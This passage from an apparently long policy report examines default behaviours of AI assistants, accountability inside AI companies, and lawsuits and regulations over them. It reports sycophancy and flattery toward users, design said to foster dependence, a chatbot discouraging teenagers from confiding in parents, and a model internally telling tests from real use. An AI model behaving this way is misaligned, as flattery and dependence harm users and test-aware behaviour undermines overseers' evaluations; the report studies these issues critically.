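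### Effects that appear only in wide use

OpenAI has replied to criticism of its testing by saying that no test catches everything. It wrote in May 2025 that small shifts in a model's tone or style can be hard to catch in advance, and that it learns about such problems, and about what matters to people, partly from how they use the product.

This is partly right, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Some harms are also slow to appear, so a company can't learn in a week whether a warmer voice makes people dependent over a year.

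But the reply conflates three kinds of effect. One kind shows up only in the finished product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences using two research assistants and an ordinary chat window, so finding such effects requires testing the finished product, but not releasing it to everyone.

Other effects are rare. In the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, severe distortion of a user's beliefs occurred in about 0.076% of conversations. If the true rate is *p*, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of including at least one case is

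*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

which comes to about 3,900. To learn whether a new default had doubled the rate, a company would need far more. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change), it would take roughly 31,000 conversations with the old version and 31,000 with the new. That is a lot of reading for a university, but OpenAI could get the conversations from an A/B test with a tiny fraction of its users, and a language model can do the first round of grading.

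The April 2025 A/B test failed for a different reason. According to OpenAI, it lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Releasing the same update to everyone and tracking the same signals would have shown little more.

The reply is most convincing for slow effects, because a company that spent a year testing each change in tone could release very few. But the company then needs to measure those effects after release. It could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old default for several months, with their consent, and compare how they fare with users on the new one. OpenAI could have done this for each of the 17 changes it announced, and may have done so for some, but its release notes include no such results.

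## Who is accountable for a default

OpenAI decides whether anyone runs such a comparison. If nobody does, and a default turns out to have harmed people, they may want to know who is accountable. Accountability has three parts: controlling the default, owing an explanation to the people it affected, and bearing some of the consequences. These can fall to different people. A support agent who apologises for ChatGPT's new tone is explaining somebody else's decision, while a manager who approved the change and then moved to another company may never have to explain it or bear any of the consequences.

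### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge can be unfair if they didn't know, and blaming everybody equally ignores how much each person did. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known.

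The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that people accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

Suppose a housing charity builds an advice service on an OpenAI model, and the assistant ends almost every answer by offering to do something else. A tenant with a broken boiler accepts its offer to draft a letter saying they will withhold rent. The tenant sends the letter, stops paying, and gets an eviction notice.

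| Who | Part in the closing offer | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Rewarded answers that people liked | They never told the model to make offers |
| Product team | Tested the model and released it | Users in the test seemed happy |
| Executives | Set a target for daily use | They never mentioned closing offers |
| The charity | Could have banned offers in its own instructions | It assumed OpenAI had tested the model's habits |
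| The tenant | Accepted the offer and left suggestions on | They didn't know there was a switch |

Each excuse is plausible, and if we accept them all, nobody is accountable for the letter. But the first three groups work for the same company, so the tenant can hold OpenAI to account without working out which employee did what. Individual roles matter more for prevention, because somebody has to have the authority to stop a release.

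### Who decides inside the companies

Until September 2025, OpenAI had a Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers, who shaped its models' personality and worked on reducing sycophancy. TechCrunch reported that month that the company was moving them into its larger post-training group, and that the team's founder, Joanne Jang, was leaving to start a new research group. According to a staff memo, the aim was to bring this work closer to core model development. The move puts the specialists nearer to the people who set the reward signals, but it may also make it harder for them to raise concerns as a group. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly raised such concerns before the April 2025 update.

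After withdrawing that update, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, but it didn't say who would decide. It is more specific about catastrophic risks, for which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges, without citing a source, that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If this is true, Altman is accountable for memory being on by default.

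Anthropic has named the philosopher Amanda Askell as the leader of its work on Claude's character, and she is also the main author of Claude's constitution. The company doesn't appear to have named anyone as responsible for the Claude app's defaults, such as memory. In 2024, Google moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, which trains the models. One organisation therefore controls both the model and the product, but the public knows little about who approves changes to Gemini's manner.

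The most detailed public record of an approval comes from Meta. According to Reuters, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved internal standards that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta later called the passages that allowed this an error. Each department may have checked only what it saw as its own part, which would be a textbook case of the problem of many hands.

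xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's system prompt, but an employee bypassed it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to prevent staff from editing it without review. Grok still posted antisemitic content less than two months later.

Outsiders can't name the person at any of these five companies who decided how long a default answer should be or whether it should end with an offer of further help. Government investigators may find out more. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they develop and approve chatbot characters and how they make money from engagement. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have also written to 13 companies about sycophancy, in a letter published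 by the Iowa Attorney General.

A coalition of attorneys general then began investigating OpenAI. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a subpoena served on 12 June 2026 for 42 states demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI told reporters that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The records could include A/B test results that OpenAI has never published.

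### How a default becomes a legal question

In the United States, people who blame an assistant for harm have mostly relied on two older bodies of law, product liability and consumer protection.

A product can have a design defect even if the factory made it exactly as planned. Florida's complaint uses both of the usual tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which plaintiffs often try to show by describing a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. That argument suits defaults unusually well because the company often already offers the alternative. OpenAI can't easily argue that ChatGPT without memory is impractical when any user can turn memory off.

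Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which is harder. They have to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened with the alternative default, but a person in distress might have received a similar answer even with memory off.

Consumer protection law covers deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Under the test that Florida cites, it is unfair if it causes substantial injury that isn't outweighed by benefits and that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided. Whether users could reasonably have avoided harm by customising their assistant is therefore a legal question. OpenAI could argue that users can change the defaults in the settings menu, and a state could reply that very few people seem to open it.

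### What the complaints allege about defaults

The first influential ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people and had made her son dependent on them. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She didn't find that the design was defective, and no jury will, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

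Raine v. OpenAI more directly concerns the defaults of a general assistant. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They allege that OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o features that foster psychological dependence, including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to keep conversations going. Their claim therefore covers memory, persona and follow-up prompts, three of the four defaults this report examines.

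Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, is the most explicit about defaults. The state alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default in 2024, and that memory helped ChatGPT simulate a personal connection and draw people into longer use. It objects to ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, which it says leads users, especially young ones, to treat the software as a friend. It also alleges that ChatGPT consistently suggests ways to continue the conversation, and that OpenAI benefits through more training data and more expensive subscriptions.

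One example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, a former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The state also alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and that he bought one immediately.

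Some of Florida's claims go further than the public evidence. The state says OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate people into deeper conversations. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI withdrawing its most flattering update within days and calling it a mistake. It would be easier to show that OpenAI, despite warnings from its own staff, released a version partly because people came back to it more often. Florida also cites the OpenAI and MIT trial as evidence that heavy use makes people lonelier, but participants in that trial chose how long to talk.

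On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependence. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

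In these eight suits, persona matters mainly as evidence of intent. The states don't have to prove that a warm manner is a defect if they can prove that OpenAI made false promises about safety. The suits could still change defaults, because the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

Private plaintiffs make the point about design more directly. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, calls what happened to him the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". Another plaintiff, Chesterton, blames her breakdown on persistent memory, imitated empathy and flattery, and singles out the default memory function of April 2025, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

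### OpenAI's defences and where the cases stand

OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In reply to the eight states, it pointed to its protections for teenagers, parental controls and break reminders. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures may well be right, but they describe teenage users overall, so they don't rebut a claim about a small number of heavy users.

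The broadest defence is that product liability doesn't apply. Plaintiffs in three suits blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI has also invoked freedom of speech, a defence that one victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

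Both defences are stronger for facts than for defaults. If a court held OpenAI liable for accurately describing how a gun works, it would be hard to see why a library wouldn't be liable too. But turning memory on by default doesn't convey an idea, and Conway's ruling in Garcia drew a similar distinction between claims about design and claims about expression. Follow-up offers at the end of a response and a warm tone are harder to classify because they consist of words.

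| Case | Court | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court in Florida | Settled, with no finding that the design was defective |
| Raine v. OpenAI | California state court in San Francisco | Coordinated with other ChatGPT cases and not yet tried |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Florida state court | Returned from federal court in September 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | A state court in each | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

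California's courts first coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases in February 2026 (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)), and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. By August, the judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

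A federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary halt to the development of new OpenAI models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The halt would not change the defaults of the models people already use.

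California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and Oregon's sued it over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). An unofficial count of injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI had already reached about 80 in October (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). Other companies face similar claims. Kentucky brought the first state suit over a chatbot, against Character Technologies, and cited the app's human-like design (Bloomberg Law, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026).

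### Rules that reach defaults directly

Lawsuits come after the harm. A few laws regulate defaults in advance, mostly those that make an assistant seem human.

| Rule | Default it touches | Who enforces it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Persona: disclosure that the companion isn't human, and break reminders for minors | Injured users, through the courts | Since 1 January 2026 |
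| New York's AI companion law | Persona: reminders to everyone that they aren't talking to a person | The state attorney general | Since 5 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Any default that manipulates people and causes significant harm | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), protection by default | Memory | National data protection authorities | Since May 2018 |
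| EU Digital Fairness Act | Probably follow-up prompts, as part of addictive design | Undecided | No, still planned |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Persona and long sessions | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Since July 2026 |

New York's definition of an AI companion depends partly on defaults. It covers systems that simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. So a company could bring an assistant under the law by changing its memory and follow-up prompts, even if it never called the product a companion. It would then have to show a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companies that don't comply.

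California's law also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and it uses the word "default". When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. If average use is under 15 minutes a day, as OpenAI reports, most teenagers would never see that reminder, though the heaviest users might.

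An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. It would have covered follow-up prompts directly, but would have been hard to apply because useful clarifying questions also increase engagement.

The EU's ban on manipulation covers techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A teaser about a tax deduction might count as such a technique, but it would hardly meet the harm requirement. A companion that pretends to be a woman waiting in New York is much more likely to fall under the ban.

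The oldest rule about defaults is in Europe's data protection law, which says that by default a company may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This rule may be why most free users in Europe had to opt in before ChatGPT could refer to their past chats, although OpenAI didn't give it as the reason. If so, a law can change a default without specifying what the default should be.

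China goes furthest in regulating users' dependence on AI. A December 2025 draft of its rules told providers not to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A regulator could check the reminder by timing a session, but would need internal company documents to check the design goal.

None of these rules deals with response length.

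### Where responsibility should lie

In the earlier example of a mistaken belief, ChatGPT recorded in March that someone was comfortable holding shares for a year at a time, and in June it suggested a share fund for their house deposit. Suppose they invested £50,000 and lost £10,000 when the market fell just before they needed the money. They had never opened the memory settings and didn't know the note existed.

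On one view, the company that sets the default should be responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. OpenAI could have told the model never to treat a user's beliefs as facts, an instruction that helped in published tests. Otherwise, hundreds of millions of people would have to learn how memory works. OpenAI also had nearly all the control and is the only party that could explain what happened.

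The main risk of holding companies liable is that they would overreact. A company that had to pay for every loss might refuse to discuss money, or switch memory off even for users who benefit from it, such as the vegetarian and the photographer. Human advisers are liable for investment losses only when their advice was careless. Under a similar standard for defaults, a company would be liable if it had failed to test for a foreseeable fault or to act on the result. This would also give companies a reason to keep good records.

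A second view is that the people who can change a default are responsible for it. The saver supplied the false belief, made the investment and could have asked someone else. OpenAI's terms warn users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. This view works well for emoji, and fairly well for a persona that someone picked from a menu, if the menu listed the drawbacks. It works badly here because the saver had no reason to look for a setting they didn't know about. The icon that lists an answer's sources would have helped only if they were already suspicious.

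The second view is more convincing when a business has built the service. If the saver had been using a bank's assistant, the bank would have decided whether to turn memory on, and it knows far more than its customers about the risks of shares. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the tribunal held the airline responsible, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the housing charity with the eviction notice can't test a model as thoroughly as a bank can, so it should bear less of the responsibility.

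On the third view, regulators should set a minimum standard for all companies. It would protect people who never read a settings page, and honest companies wouldn't lose customers by following it if their rivals had to follow it too. Yet the existing rules would have done little for the saver. A reminder that ChatGPT isn't human would have been irrelevant, and a ban on manipulative techniques probably wouldn't cover a badly used note. Legislators have mostly written these rules in response to harms that were already well known, such as the deaths of teenagers who used companion apps. A more useful standard for this case would require an assistant to show users any fact it has inferred about them that affects its advice on money or health.

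In the saver's case, the first view is the most persuasive, because the saver could change the setting only in theory. The saver would bear more responsibility if the company made the setting's effect visible. If the answer had begun "Because you seem comfortable holding shares for a year", the saver could have reconsidered, and going ahead would have been much more their own decision.

Even so, the saver might recover nothing, because American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, also excludes them. The saver would have to rely on negligence or consumer protection law, and would still need to prove that the note changed the advice. The best test would be to ask the June question again without the note, using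 the same model and system prompt. Only OpenAI could run this test, and it would need to have kept both the model and the prompt.
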